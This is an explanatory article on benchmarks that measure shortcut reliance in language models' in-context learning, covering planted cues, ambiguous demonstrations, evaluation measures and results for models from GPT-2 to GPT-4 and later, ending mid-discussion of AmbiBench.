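# Benchmarks for shortcut reliance in in-context learning: what each can and cannot reveal

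## What a shortcut is when a model learns from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set in training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples, called demonstrations, each pairing an input with its label. After the demonstrations came the query, a new input for the model to complete.

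A short prompt for sorting reviews might begin "A warm and very funny film. Label: 1", go on with "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. Label: 0", and end, after more of the same, with "I smiled all the way through this film. Label:". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and its prediction is the most probable label:

prediction = the label y that maximises p(y | demonstrations, query)

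Training fixes the function p, and the prompt supplies everything p is conditioned on. An observer sees only the labels the model outputs and must infer from them which rule it applied.

### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose a prompt contains eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested this example on GPT-3 models. The person who wrote the prompt wants the model to label reviews by sentiment, which is the intended rule. But topic predicts the labels just as well, so it is a cue, meaning a feature of the input or prompt that can predict the label without the intended rule. A model that answers 1 whenever the text is about a film is using a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a cue, works on familiar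 inputs, and fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. This shortcut would give a negative film review the wrong label.

Nothing in the sixteen reviews makes sentiment the rule and topic the shortcut. An editor who wanted to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews could have written the same prompt, and sentiment would then be the shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still had no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and the paper's own definition identifies a shortcut only by comparing two features. Every benchmark in this area thus depends on its designers' decision about what the prompt was for, and its score is open to dispute wherever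 that decision is.

Adding more demonstrations that fit several rules does not establish which rule is intended. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models of 30 and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight demonstrations from one of two pools. The examples in the first pool fit several rules, while those in the second pointed more strongly to a single rule. Accuracy was consistently higher with the second pool, and its advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

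### From fine-tuned models to prompts

The idea of a shortcut predates prompting. Geirhos and colleagues used it to group together various failures of neural networks trained on large labelled datasets. An image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. A system that detected pneumonia in X-rays did poorly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions partly on that hospital's pneumonia rate. BERT, a language model that researchers usually fine-tune (train further on examples of one task), could beat chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting the word "not". In each case the model relied on a rule that worked on test items from the same source as the training data but failed elsewhere.

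Brown and colleagues hoped that prompting would ease this problem. They wrote that a few demonstrations leave a model less room to absorb the quirks of a large but narrow dataset, and that a prompt with no demonstrations should avoid spurious correlations unless these are very widespread in the training corpus. Research from 2023 on weakened this hope. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, inserted trigger words and sentences into demonstrations and found that models used them to choose labels. To their knowledge, it was the first study of shortcuts without any training. Si and colleagues published their work on ambiguous prompts the same year. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the same weakness in models conventionally trained to learn classification tasks in context.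 Coverage has been patchy, and *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) described statistical cues such as text length as largely ignored in work on prompts, although they had been widely studied in fine-tuned models.

### Why the two rules have to disagree

For a new positive film review, sentiment and topic both give the label 1, so a model that applies either rule answers correctly. Even a thousand correct answers to such queries would be compatible with a model that doesn't use sentiment at all. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a small network that learned to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position varied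 independently of shape.

A disambiguating query separates the rules because the cue and the intended rule give different answers to it. For the review prompt, these queries are positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. Si and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let h₁(x) be the label that sentiment gives to a text x, and h₂(x) the label that topic gives. Then h₁(x) = h₂(x) for every x in the demonstrations, and h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for every x in the test set. If the model answers 1 to "Best noodles in town", that is evidence that it uses sentiment, while 0 is evidence that it uses topic, though a single answer proves little.

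Testing on a different dataset helps reveal a shortcut only to the extent that the dataset contains queries on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to the question's words in the passage. The two rankings agreed well when accuracy was measured on TriviaQA (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is full agreement), but hardly at all when it was measured on NaturalQuestions (0.09). SQuAD's own validation questions gave 0.70. Part of the explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts, so a model that relies on one can still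 answer the new questions correctly. These models were fine-tuned, but the same reasoning applies without fine-tuning.

Researchers can collect disambiguating queries, as Si and colleagues did, or make them. They can insert a cue for one label into a query whose correct label is the other, or edit a query until its correct label changes, as in contrast sets. HANS, a test set for judging whether one sentence follows from another, consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words, including many where the overlap suggests the wrong answer. When no disambiguating query is available, researchers can change the labels in the demonstrations and check whether the answers follow the new labels, or delete the question and check whether the model still finds the answer. The two rules predict different behaviour in both cases.

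### Acquired and imported shortcuts

Suppose the model answers 0 to the noodle review. It may have learned from the demonstrations that restaurants go with the label 0, which would be an acquired shortcut. Or it may favour 0 because of its training, whatever the demonstrations contain, which would be an imported shortcut. The output is the same in both cases, but the model learned only the acquired shortcut from the prompt. A test that cannot tell the two apart therefore measures a mixture of learning from the prompt and the model's training history. Its score can change when a developer changes the training data, even if the model's use of demonstrations does not change. Better demonstrations can remove the source of an acquired shortcut but may do nothing about an imported one.

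Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it met in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the distinction a precise form. In task recognition the model uses the demonstration inputs and the labels, but not the pairing between them:

p(y | query, pairs of inputs and labels) = p(y | query, inputs, labels)

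Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would then make no difference, whereas in task learning it would, because the model learns a new mapping from how inputs and labels are paired. On this account, a model that acquires a shortcut from topic to label is doing task learning but has learned the wrong mapping. Pan and colleagues also found that even arbitrary labels carry associations from training, and that "0" tends to be associated with negative. A model that sorts by sentiment in the review prompt may therefore succeed partly because of the digits. To counter this, they drew a new random assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

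The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification on the same distinction. It lists four types of imported shortcuts, which it calls "instinctive", and six types of acquired ones.

| Origin | Type in the survey | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | Vanilla-label bias | A preference for certain label words, often frequent ones, whatever the prompt |
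| Imported | Context-label bias | The order and format of the prompt, such as which option comes first |
| Imported | Domain-label bias | Prior knowledge tied to the task or its label words |
| Imported | Reasoning-label bias | A superficial route to the answer in place of the reasoning steps |
| Acquired | Lexicon | A word, sign or phrase that accompanies one label |
| Acquired | Concept | A kind of thing, for instance cities in negative texts and countries in positive ones |
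| Acquired | Overlap | Words that two parts of the input share |
| Acquired | Position | Where in the text the answer or a given passage stands |
| Acquired | Text style | A manner of writing, such as Shakespearean English |
| Acquired | Group dynamics | The other labels or options, such as the most frequent label in the demonstrations |

The list is a useful inventory of cues but a less reliable guide to where a shortcut came from. It classifies a model's tendency to repeat the labels nearest the end of the prompt as imported and its tendency to repeat the most frequent label as acquired, although both depend on the demonstrations. It also classifies a preference for the one odd number among even options as acquired, although a model could show that preference with no demonstrations. Determining a shortcut's origin therefore takes a control, because the type of cue is not enough. Song and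 colleagues themselves warn that studies of acquired shortcuts may reach biased conclusions if imported ones are still present. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggests a reason to expect such mixing, which is that associations from training may be interfering when a model fails to learn the intended task from its demonstrations.

The simplest control is to remove the demonstrations. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with FakeContext-Bench, which has 3,500 items whose demonstrations consistently follow a false, pseudoscientific rule. Each query has one answer under that rule and a different one in reality, and the real one counts as correct. Among answers that matched either one, removing the demonstrations from prompts to Qwen3 base models raised the share that matched reality by an average of 29.83 percentage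 points. Removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.53 points, so most of the error came from the demonstrations. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the model should not apply the rule in the prompt, so a model that ignored its demonstrations altogether would do very well. Following the demonstrations may also not always be a mistake, because the prompts never mark the rule as false and only hint that it does not hold, for example by presenting it as someone's personal theory.

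### Accuracy drop, cue-following rate and accuracy gap

Most results on shortcuts use one of three measures. The accuracy drop is accuracy without the cue minus accuracy with it. The cue-following rate is the share of disambiguating queries on which the model gives the answer the cue predicts. The accuracy gap is accuracy on queries where the cue predicts the right answer minus accuracy on queries where it predicts a wrong one.

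If a model answers 90 of 100 two-label disambiguating queries correctly without the cue and 60 with it, its accuracy drops by 30 points. With only two labels, every wrong answer is also the cue's answer, so the cue-following rate is 40%. But the model already got 10 queries wrong without the cue. If it still gets those 10 wrong, the cue changed 30 answers, and saying that the model "follows the cue 40% of the time" overstates the cue's influence by a third. If some of the earlier errors became correct answers, the cue changed more than 30, which only a query-by-query comparison will show. A weaker model that gets 60 right without the cue and 55 with it has a higher cue-following rate, 45%, although its accuracy drops by only 5 points. Pure guessing gives a cue-following rate of 50%.

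The drop in accuracy has its own weakness as a measure, because an inserted cue can damage the text as well as mislead the model. Tang and colleagues, who rely on this measure, therefore also tested the trigger in the demonstrations alone and in the queries alone. Accuracy changed by less than five points in most cases, so damaged text is unlikely to explain the much larger drops when the trigger was in both.

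When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can be wrong without following the cue. Li and colleagues sort each response into reality, context or other, and leave the last group out of their main score. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer on 49.57% of items, the demonstrated rule's answer on 40.43%, and something else on 10.00%. Its score is 49.57 / (49.57 + 40.43), or 55.08%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 13.56%. Few of its errors were unrelated to the demonstrated rule, whose answer it gave on 81.94% of items.

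These measures go by many names. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls the cue-following rate the "shortcut rate", and Si and colleagues' "h-accuracy" is the same quantity when h is the cue. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) calls the accuracy gap the "robustness gap", while Štefánik and colleagues express it as a relative loss. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), the most common measure for spurious correlations across machine learning is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of test items. For the review prompt, the groups would be the four combinations of topic and sentiment, and a model that sorted purely by topic would score zero on two of them.

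The accuracy gap can mislead because it compares different queries. Suppose researchers plant a word in the positive demonstrations of a two-label task. The word then points to the right answer on positive queries and the wrong answer on negative ones. A model that leans towards "positive" on every input will show a gap even if the word has no effect on it. Researchers can remove the part of the gap caused by this bias by measuring the gap on the same queries without the word and subtracting it.

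## Cues planted in the demonstrations

A direct way to test whether a model learns shortcuts from its prompt is to put one there. Researchers choose a feature unrelated to the task, add it to the demonstrations of one label, and check whether it changes the model's answers to new queries. A planted cue is easier to study than one that already occurs in a dataset, because researchers know which demonstrations contain it and can remove it to see how the answers change as a result.

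### The protocol step by step

The experiment by Tang and colleagues is the standard example. For a prompt that sorts film reviews by sentiment, the steps are these:

1. Choose a cue with no sentiment of its own, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", and a target label, say positive.
2. Add the cue to the end of each positive demonstration and leave the negative ones alone. The prompt now supports two rules, one from the meaning of the review to the label and one from the cue to the label.
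3. Add the same cue to the end of queries whose correct label is negative. These are disambiguating queries, because sentiment gives "negative" and the cue gives "positive".
4. Subtract accuracy on these queries from accuracy with the original prompt and the original queries.

The cues ranged from letter strings such as "cf" and single symbols to common words, rare words such as "solipsism", whole sentences, and texts rewritten in a Shakespearean or biblical style. The main results use one word and one sentence. The paper gives the word as "water" when describing the set-up but as "movie" in the results. This discrepancy matters a little because "movie" fits naturally in a film review.

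Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT (1.3 to 13 billion parameters), a family of open models from Meta. The tasks were sentiment in film reviews (the datasets SST2 and MR), sentiment in product reviews (CR) and offensive language in social media posts (OLID). Each prompt had four demonstrations. Because accuracy varies greatly with the demonstrations chosen, they ranked the candidate prompts on a validation set and averaged the results of the ten best. The results therefore describe prompts that work well without a cue. This choice probably doesn't create the effect, since picking better demonstrations did not remove it in a separate comparison of good, medium and bad ones. Changing the template around the demonstrations also made little difference.

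The table gives the accuracy without the cue, in percent, and the change in percentage points when both the demonstrations and the queries contained the cue.

| Model | SST2, no cue | Sentence | Word | CR, no cue | Sentence | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.21 | −4.10 | −0.21 | 52.38 | −42.52 | −2.03 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.32 | −48.08 | −51.12 | 60.04 | −49.65 | −8.56 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.08 | −21.83 | −5.75 | 90.08 | −49.76 | −7.78 |
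| OPT-2.7B | 86.12 | −27.36 | −0.82 | 89.28 | −58.56 | −3.77 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.51 | −23.61 | −8.51 | 89.02 | −49.19 | −5.39 |
| OPT-13B | 96.03 | −33.72 | −20.63 | 92.27 | −34.58 | −24.39 |

The sentence cue lowered accuracy more than the word cue in every case except GPT-2 large on SST2. Some models fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. OPT-2.7B got 30.72% of the product reviews right with the sentence cue, so it gave the cue's label to about 69% of them. On OLID, OPT-13B's accuracy fell 32.18 points from 80.13%. Both GPT-2 models called every OLID post offensive, and Tang and colleagues left them out. They conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but later work disputes this.

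### Separating a learned cue from damaged text

Part of OPT-13B's 33.72-point drop could come from the cue sentence damaging the demonstrations or the queries. Tang and colleagues ran controls with the cue in only the demonstrations or only the queries, which limit how large that part could be. OPT-13B's accuracy with the sentence cue on SST2 was as follows.

| | Queries without the cue | Queries with the cue |
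|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without the cue | 96.03% | within 4 points of 96.03% |
| Demonstrations with the cue | 92.47% | 62.31% |

The top right cell is an upper bound because the paper reports only that the difference was under 4 points on all datasets. If the two kinds of damage are additive, they account for at most 3.56 + 4 = 7.56 points of the drop, and the remaining points, at least 26.16, appear only when the demonstrations and the query share the cue.

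This excess is the evidence that the model acquired a shortcut. If the model had already associated the sentence with "positive" from its training, putting the sentence in the queries alone would have lowered accuracy. If the sentence had merely spoiled the demonstrations, accuracy on clean queries would have fallen too. Neither drop was large, so the most likely explanation is that the model learned from the demonstrations which label goes with the sentence. The additive assumption could be wrong, since a slightly worse prompt and a slightly confusing query may do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. But the combined harm would have to be more than four times that sum to explain the result. The same subtraction leaves no excess to explain for OPT-2.7B with the word cue on SST2, where the total drop was 0.82 points.

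The controls have a gap, however. For a given target label, the queries in step 3 all have the other label, whereas the demonstrations-only control includes queries with both labels. Suppose the altered demonstrations made a model answer "positive" to every query, with or without the cue. It would score 50% on a balanced set of clean queries and 0% on the negative queries with the cue, which would look like a very strong shortcut. GPT-2 base's results on product reviews closely fit this pattern. Its accuracy was near chance without the cue (52.38%) and with the sentence in the demonstrations only (51.02%), then fell to 9.86% with the sentence in both the demonstrations and the query.

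OPT-13B does not fit this explanation. With the sentence in the demonstrations, the model still labelled 92.47% of clean queries correctly, so if the two labels are equally common, it missed at most about 15% of the queries with either label. It missed 37.69% of the queries that contained the sentence. Even allowing another 4 points for damage to the queries, nearly 19 points of the drop depend on the cue being in both the demonstrations and the query. As with the accuracy gap, measuring the same negative queries without the cue would be simpler.

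Tang and colleagues also masked the words of the prompt one at a time and measured how much each affected the prediction. The planted word had a large effect on predictions for the disambiguating queries. They suggest this technique could help detect shortcuts in prompts, which would be more useful for cues that nobody planted.

### Position, type and frequency

On SST2, the cue did the most harm at the end of the text and the least when its position was random. The main experiments put it at the end, so their results come from the most damaging of the three placements that Tang and colleagues tried. Their results on information extraction fit this pattern. In one of these tasks, the model had to find the director's name in a question about a film. The demonstrations had "##" on both sides of that name, but the queries had it around an actor's name. OPT-13B lost 7.89 points on this task with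 a letter cue and 6.60 with a word cue, far less than it usually lost in classification. Tang and colleagues suspect that the cue was weaker because its position changed from one text to the next. GPT-2 large lost much more, 44.40 points with the word cue.

The choice of word made less difference. Common words, rare words, letters and symbols had broadly similar effects, although rare words did slightly more harm to OPT models and symbols did considerably more to GPT-2 base. Repeating the cue word up to eight times increased the drop. Writing style also worked as a cue. This is perhaps the most relevant finding for ordinary prompts, because all the formal texts in a set of real examples could easily share one label. Adding demonstrations reduced the drop somewhat. The drop was largest with two demonstrations for the three smaller OPT models and with four for OPT-13B.

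Surprisingly, in prompts with eight demonstrations, a cue in one demonstration lowered accuracy more than a cue in four. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can pick up a pattern from a single example. That would explain why one example is enough, but not why it does more harm than four. If four of the eight demonstrations have the target label and all four contain the cue, then the cue predicts that label and its absence predicts the other. If only one contains the cue, the other three show that the label does not require it, so a learner that weighed the evidence would rely on the cue less. Perhaps a sentence that occurs only once in the prompt stands out, and the model copies the label of the one demonstration that the query resembles. This is a guess, because the two controls were not repeated at each frequency.

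In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that frequency had the opposite effect on fine-tuned models. They built a benchmark of seven kinds of cue with adjustable strength. For instance, they added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews of restaurants and businesses, to 25%, 50% and 75% of the two-, three- and four-star reviews, and to all of the five-star reviews. A multiplier between 0 and 1 scales these percentages down. They then tested the models on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed, and the difference in score shrank as they reduced the multiplier. Fine-tuning on thousands of texts is a different process from reading eight, so this does not refute the result for prompts, but it does make that result worth replicating.

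### How much a planted cue can show

Because the researchers control where the cue goes, the experiment with its controls establishes that a known cue can cause wrong answers. It doesn't estimate how often the prompts people write contain such a cue. Hardly anyone attaches "This is a shortcut." to every positive review, and a model misled by that sentence might do well on any prompt it is likely to receive. Zhou and colleagues similarly object that earlier studies, including the one by Tang and colleagues, inserted simple features without regard to the meaning of the text. Their own cues include synonyms of "honestly", mentions of countries as opposed to cities, formal and casual language, and comments on a beer's aroma in a task about its palate.

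The language models in these tests were fine-tuned, so their scores are weak evidence about in-context learning. The scores do show that the size of the effect depends heavily on the cue. On a dataset of four emotions, reversing the association between formality and label lowered the macro F1 of three Llama models by between 0.315 and 0.367. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each label equal weight. Reversing the association with countries and cities lowered it by less than 0.02. The effect also depends on the model. When the cue was the single word "honestly" in the restaurant and business reviews, the drop was 0.042 for Llama 2 7B and 0.562 for Llama 2 13B. A benchmark with only one planted cue could therefore rank the same models very differently depending on the cue chosen. Researchers could use these datasets as demonstrations and queries in prompts, where the adjustable strength of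 the cues would also allow a better test of frequency.

### Sentence constructions as cues for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Tang and colleagues avoided natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, because models did poorly on it with prompts. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this task. Its cues were grammatical constructions already present in the text, so nothing had to be inserted. It took six of these from HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. In one construction, a verb such as "knew" or "believed" introduces a clause. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails "The students ran", but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail "The tourists shouted".

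Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. In one version, eight pairs with the construction were all cases of entailment, and the other eight were ordinary pairs without entailment from another dataset, SNLI. In the other version, the construction appeared only with non-entailment. The queries were 1,000 pairs with entailment and 1,000 without, all with the same construction, so a model that followed the cue would give the same answer to all 2,000 and score 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent with no demonstrations and with each version of the prompt.

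| Construction | GPT-3.5, none | Cue for entailment | Cue for non-entailment | GPT-4, none | Cue for entailment | Cue for non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 100 | 97 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative clause, shared words | 90 | 96 | 90 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Relative clause, shared word sequence | 91 | 83 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 89 | 92 | 85 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
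| Clause under a verb | 59 | 56 | 78 | 58 | 67 | 51 |
| Adverb | 57 | 54 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 97 |

GPT-3.5 scored lower with demonstrations than without them in seven of the twelve comparisons, and GPT-4 did in two. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is easier to mislead. They also say the passive construction can mislead both models, but GPT-4 scored 100% on it throughout.

Their most striking case is GPT-4 with a clause embedded under a verb. When this construction appeared with non-entailment in the demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy was 51%, with a 98-point gap between pairs with and without entailment. It scored nearly 100% on one kind of pair and about 2% on the other, which they describe as totally biased predictions. Much of this bias was already present without demonstrations, when GPT-4 scored 58% with an 84-point gap, or about 100% on one kind and 16% on the other.

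The results for the verb and adverb constructions would make sense if each model was already biased towards one answer. In all four cases, one version of the prompt raised accuracy and the other lowered it. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59% to 78% when the verb construction appeared with non-entailment in the demonstrations, and the difference between the two kinds of pair fell from 81 points to 30. GPT-3.5 had probably been predicting entailment too often for this construction, and the demonstrations counteracted that. GPT-4 seems to have had the opposite bias, so the same kind of prompt lowered its accuracy. Wang and colleagues report the difference without its sign, so the direction of each bias is an inference. If it is right, some of the improvement came from a misleading cue that cancelled an imported bias, and the gain in accuracy does not show that the model learned the intended rule.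 Song and colleagues suggest that imported shortcuts may also make it easier for a model to acquire others from its demonstrations, which would fit the cases where the prompt made an existing bias worse.

GPT-4's gains on the two relative clauses and the prepositional phrase are harder to explain in this way, because they came with both versions of the prompt, and a cue for one answer cannot help in both directions. A more natural explanation is that the 16 examples made the task clearer and GPT-4 did not rely on the cue. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the cue from the effect of having demonstrations, because its baseline has none. A better baseline would have 16 demonstrations in which the construction occurs equally often with both answers. The prompts also contain a second cue. Pairs with the construction came from HANS, whose sentences follow templates, and the rest came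 from SNLI, so the general look of a sentence predicted the label just as well as its grammar did.

### Newer models

The models that Tang and colleagues tested are small and old by the standards of 2026, and evidence on later models comes from designs with fewer controls. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested seven ways of influencing a model's answer, including a planted cue. Their prompt began with easy multiple-choice questions that had a black square next to the correct option. The query was a harder question from the knowledge test MMLU, with the square next to an option that might be wrong. They tested three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

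Across the seven kinds of cue, these models switched to the suggested answer about 10% to 30% of the time, although some resisted particular cues. Chance variation and small changes to the prompt caused switches only 1% to 5% of the time. So the models were still influenced by the cues despite being able to reason at length. It is less clear how much of this they learned from the demonstrations, because a square beside one option looks like a hint even without any examples. Showing the square only in the query would settle that. It is also not obvious that following the square was a mistake. In one answer, Gemini reasoned that "the user wants me to follow the format of the examples", which is a fair interpretation of a prompt that fits two rules.

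The effect may well be stronger or weaker in models from late 2026. Li and colleagues' results with false pseudoscientific rules suggest that demonstrations can still mislead recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but those demonstrations taught a whole rule rather than a stray feature.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also use black squares, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, to test whether training can remove the problem. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. They applied four versions of it to two older models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using only one kind of cue, a suggested answer such as "I believe the answer is B". They then tested the models on five other kinds, including the squares and demonstrations with wrong answers. They took the questions that a model answered correctly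 without a cue and counted how often a wrong cue changed its answer to the one the cue indicated. This avoids counting ordinary errors as shortcuts.

All four methods made the models follow the suggested answer less, but the average improvement on the other five cues was smaller, and with one method Llama's average on those cues barely changed. Resistance to one cue is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, and a model trained against a published cue may score well on the benchmark that uses it without being much more robust in general.

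Gupta and colleagues also tested correct suggested answers, which lost about as much influence as wrong ones. A test with only wrong cues would miss this. Planted-cue experiments would also benefit from correct cues, because a model that follows the cue should become more accurate when it points to the right answer, while one that is merely confused by the inserted text should not. Including both correct and wrong cues would also expose a preference for one answer. Without a cue, one of the trained Gemma models chose option D on 54% of questions, which made it look more resistant to cues for the other three letters than it was.

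## Ambiguous demonstrations that fit two rules

Most planted cues do not appear in ordinary prompts. Si and colleagues set up the same conflict with features that texts already have, such as topic, length and final punctuation. Their results show which of two rules a model follows when the prompt supports both equally. It is harder to decide whether following the cue is a mistake, both for these features and for planted cues.

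### The design and its measure

The experiments covered four tasks. In each, h₁ is the label that comes with the dataset, such as sentiment, and h₂ is an alternative feature, such as whether the text ends in an exclamation mark or a period. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in random order, and both rules labelled the same eight 1 and the other eight 0. The rules disagreed on all 1,200 queries, with h₁ giving 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. Si and colleagues averaged their results over three random sets of demonstrations and adjusted the label probabilities to offset any general bias towards 0 or 1.

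If f(x) is the model's answer to a query x, the score for a rule h is:

h-accuracy = (number of queries with f(x) = h(x)) / (total number of queries)

Because there are only two labels and the rules always disagree, every answer matches exactly one rule, and the two scores add up to 1. An h₁-accuracy of 0.5 means that the model's answers matched each rule equally often, so it showed no overall preference. The score alone can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that answers 1 to every query. Both get 0.5, the second because 1 is h₁'s answer to 600 queries and h₂'s answer to the other 600.

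### Which rules GPT-3 models preferred

In January 2023, Si and colleagues compared the base GPT-3 model, Davinci, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. The table gives h₁-accuracy in percent, averaged over the alternative features for each task. A score below 50 means the model followed the alternative feature more often.

| Task and dataset | Default rule (h₁) | Alternative features (h₂) | Davinci | text-davinci-002 |
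|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (IMDb, Yelp) | Sentiment | Source, length, final punctuation, certain words, capitals | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | Whether one sentence entails the other | Genre, length, negation, shared words | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Questions on a passage (BoolQ) | Yes or no | Question word, shared words, question structure, passage length | 38.2 | 73.4 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | Toxicity | Group mentioned, length, capitals | 45.8 | 45.9 |

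Davinci and text-davinci-002 both strongly favored sentiment over almost every alternative. The exception was Davinci on the prompt with positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, where its answers matched sentiment on 56.1% of queries and topic on the rest. Text-davinci-002's answers matched sentiment on 92.4% of queries for the same prompt.

The models differed most on the two tasks that pair one text with another. Davinci leaned towards the alternative features and text-davinci-002 towards the standard labels, perhaps because that model's instruction training had included similar tasks. But Davinci's low score on sentence pairs is partly due to inability. It could barely do the task, reaching only 53.2% even when eight of the 16 demonstrations fitted entailment and contradicted the alternative. Its preferences also varied widely between features. It followed genre on 88.5%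 of queries and shared words on 69.5%, but had little or no lean towards sentence length (52.3%) and slightly preferred entailment to negation. BoolQ is better evidence of a preference. Davinci could answer many of the questions, since its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 68.8% when the labels changed from digits to "yes" and "no", but with digits it tended to follow something other than the answer.

On toxicity, neither model had a clear preference overall, although Davinci leaned towards capitals (67.6%) and length (63.4%). Here too, limited ability may partly explain the even split, as text-davinci-002 may have had trouble recognising what the annotators had called toxic. No change to the prompt raised its average accuracy on toxicity above 60.6%, whereas one change brought its average accuracy on the alternative features to 86.5%.

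### How far the prompt could move a preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards one rule or the other with four separate changes to the prompt:

- label words that name the feature, such as "positive" and "negative" for sentiment or "short" and "long" for length
- an instruction that states the rule
- a fixed explanation before each label, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1
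- eight disambiguating demonstrations in place of eight ambiguous ones

The next table shows average accuracy on the intended rule without any change, and the gain or loss in percentage points from each change. The columns for the default rule leave out sentiment, where there was little room to improve.

| Change to the prompt | Davinci, default rule | text-davinci-002, default rule | Davinci, alternative | text-davinci-002, alternative |
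|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped the base model but worked well on the model trained to follow them. Even the largest gain, 33.8 points from explanations, left text-davinci-002 following the wrong rule on more than a third of queries. Label words and explanations sometimes helped more than disambiguating demonstrations, even though only the demonstrations add new examples as evidence about the rule.

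The averages hide a sharp difference between features. The following table gives the percentage of queries on which text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment when the prompt was meant to steer it towards another feature.

| Change to the prompt | Topic | Length | Final punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Label words | 0.5 | 27.7 | 96.6 |
| Instruction | 1.1 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
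| Explanations | 26.4 | 42.6 | 50.5 |
| Disambiguating demonstrations | 0.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 |

The three preferences for sentiment over another feature look about equally strong on ambiguous prompts. Eight disambiguating demonstrations nearly eliminated the preference for sentiment over topic but barely changed the preference for sentiment over punctuation. Davinci responded more to the same evidence, and its preference for sentiment over punctuation fell from 98.3% to 73.1%. The score on ambiguous prompts is therefore a poor guide to how easily demonstrations can change a model's preference.

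### AmbiBench: can a model use the information that settles the task?

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model finds the intended rule once the prompt identifies it. It consists of short template sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum", each with two features that could determine its label, X or Y. The six features come in three pairs: subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor); type of leader (religious or secular) and pronoun gender; and presence of a proper noun and presence of a negation.

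One experiment gave each model two demonstrations that fitted both features, followed by a disambiguating query. The instruction either named the intended feature or replaced it with "[category withheld]", and each model saw 720 prompts of each kind. With the feature withheld, about 50% was the best score to expect, but such a score doesn't show whether a model prefers one feature. A model that always went by location would also average 50%, because it would be right whenever location was the intended feature and wrong whenever the subject was. The main difference from h-accuracy is that h-accuracy keeps these two cases separate.

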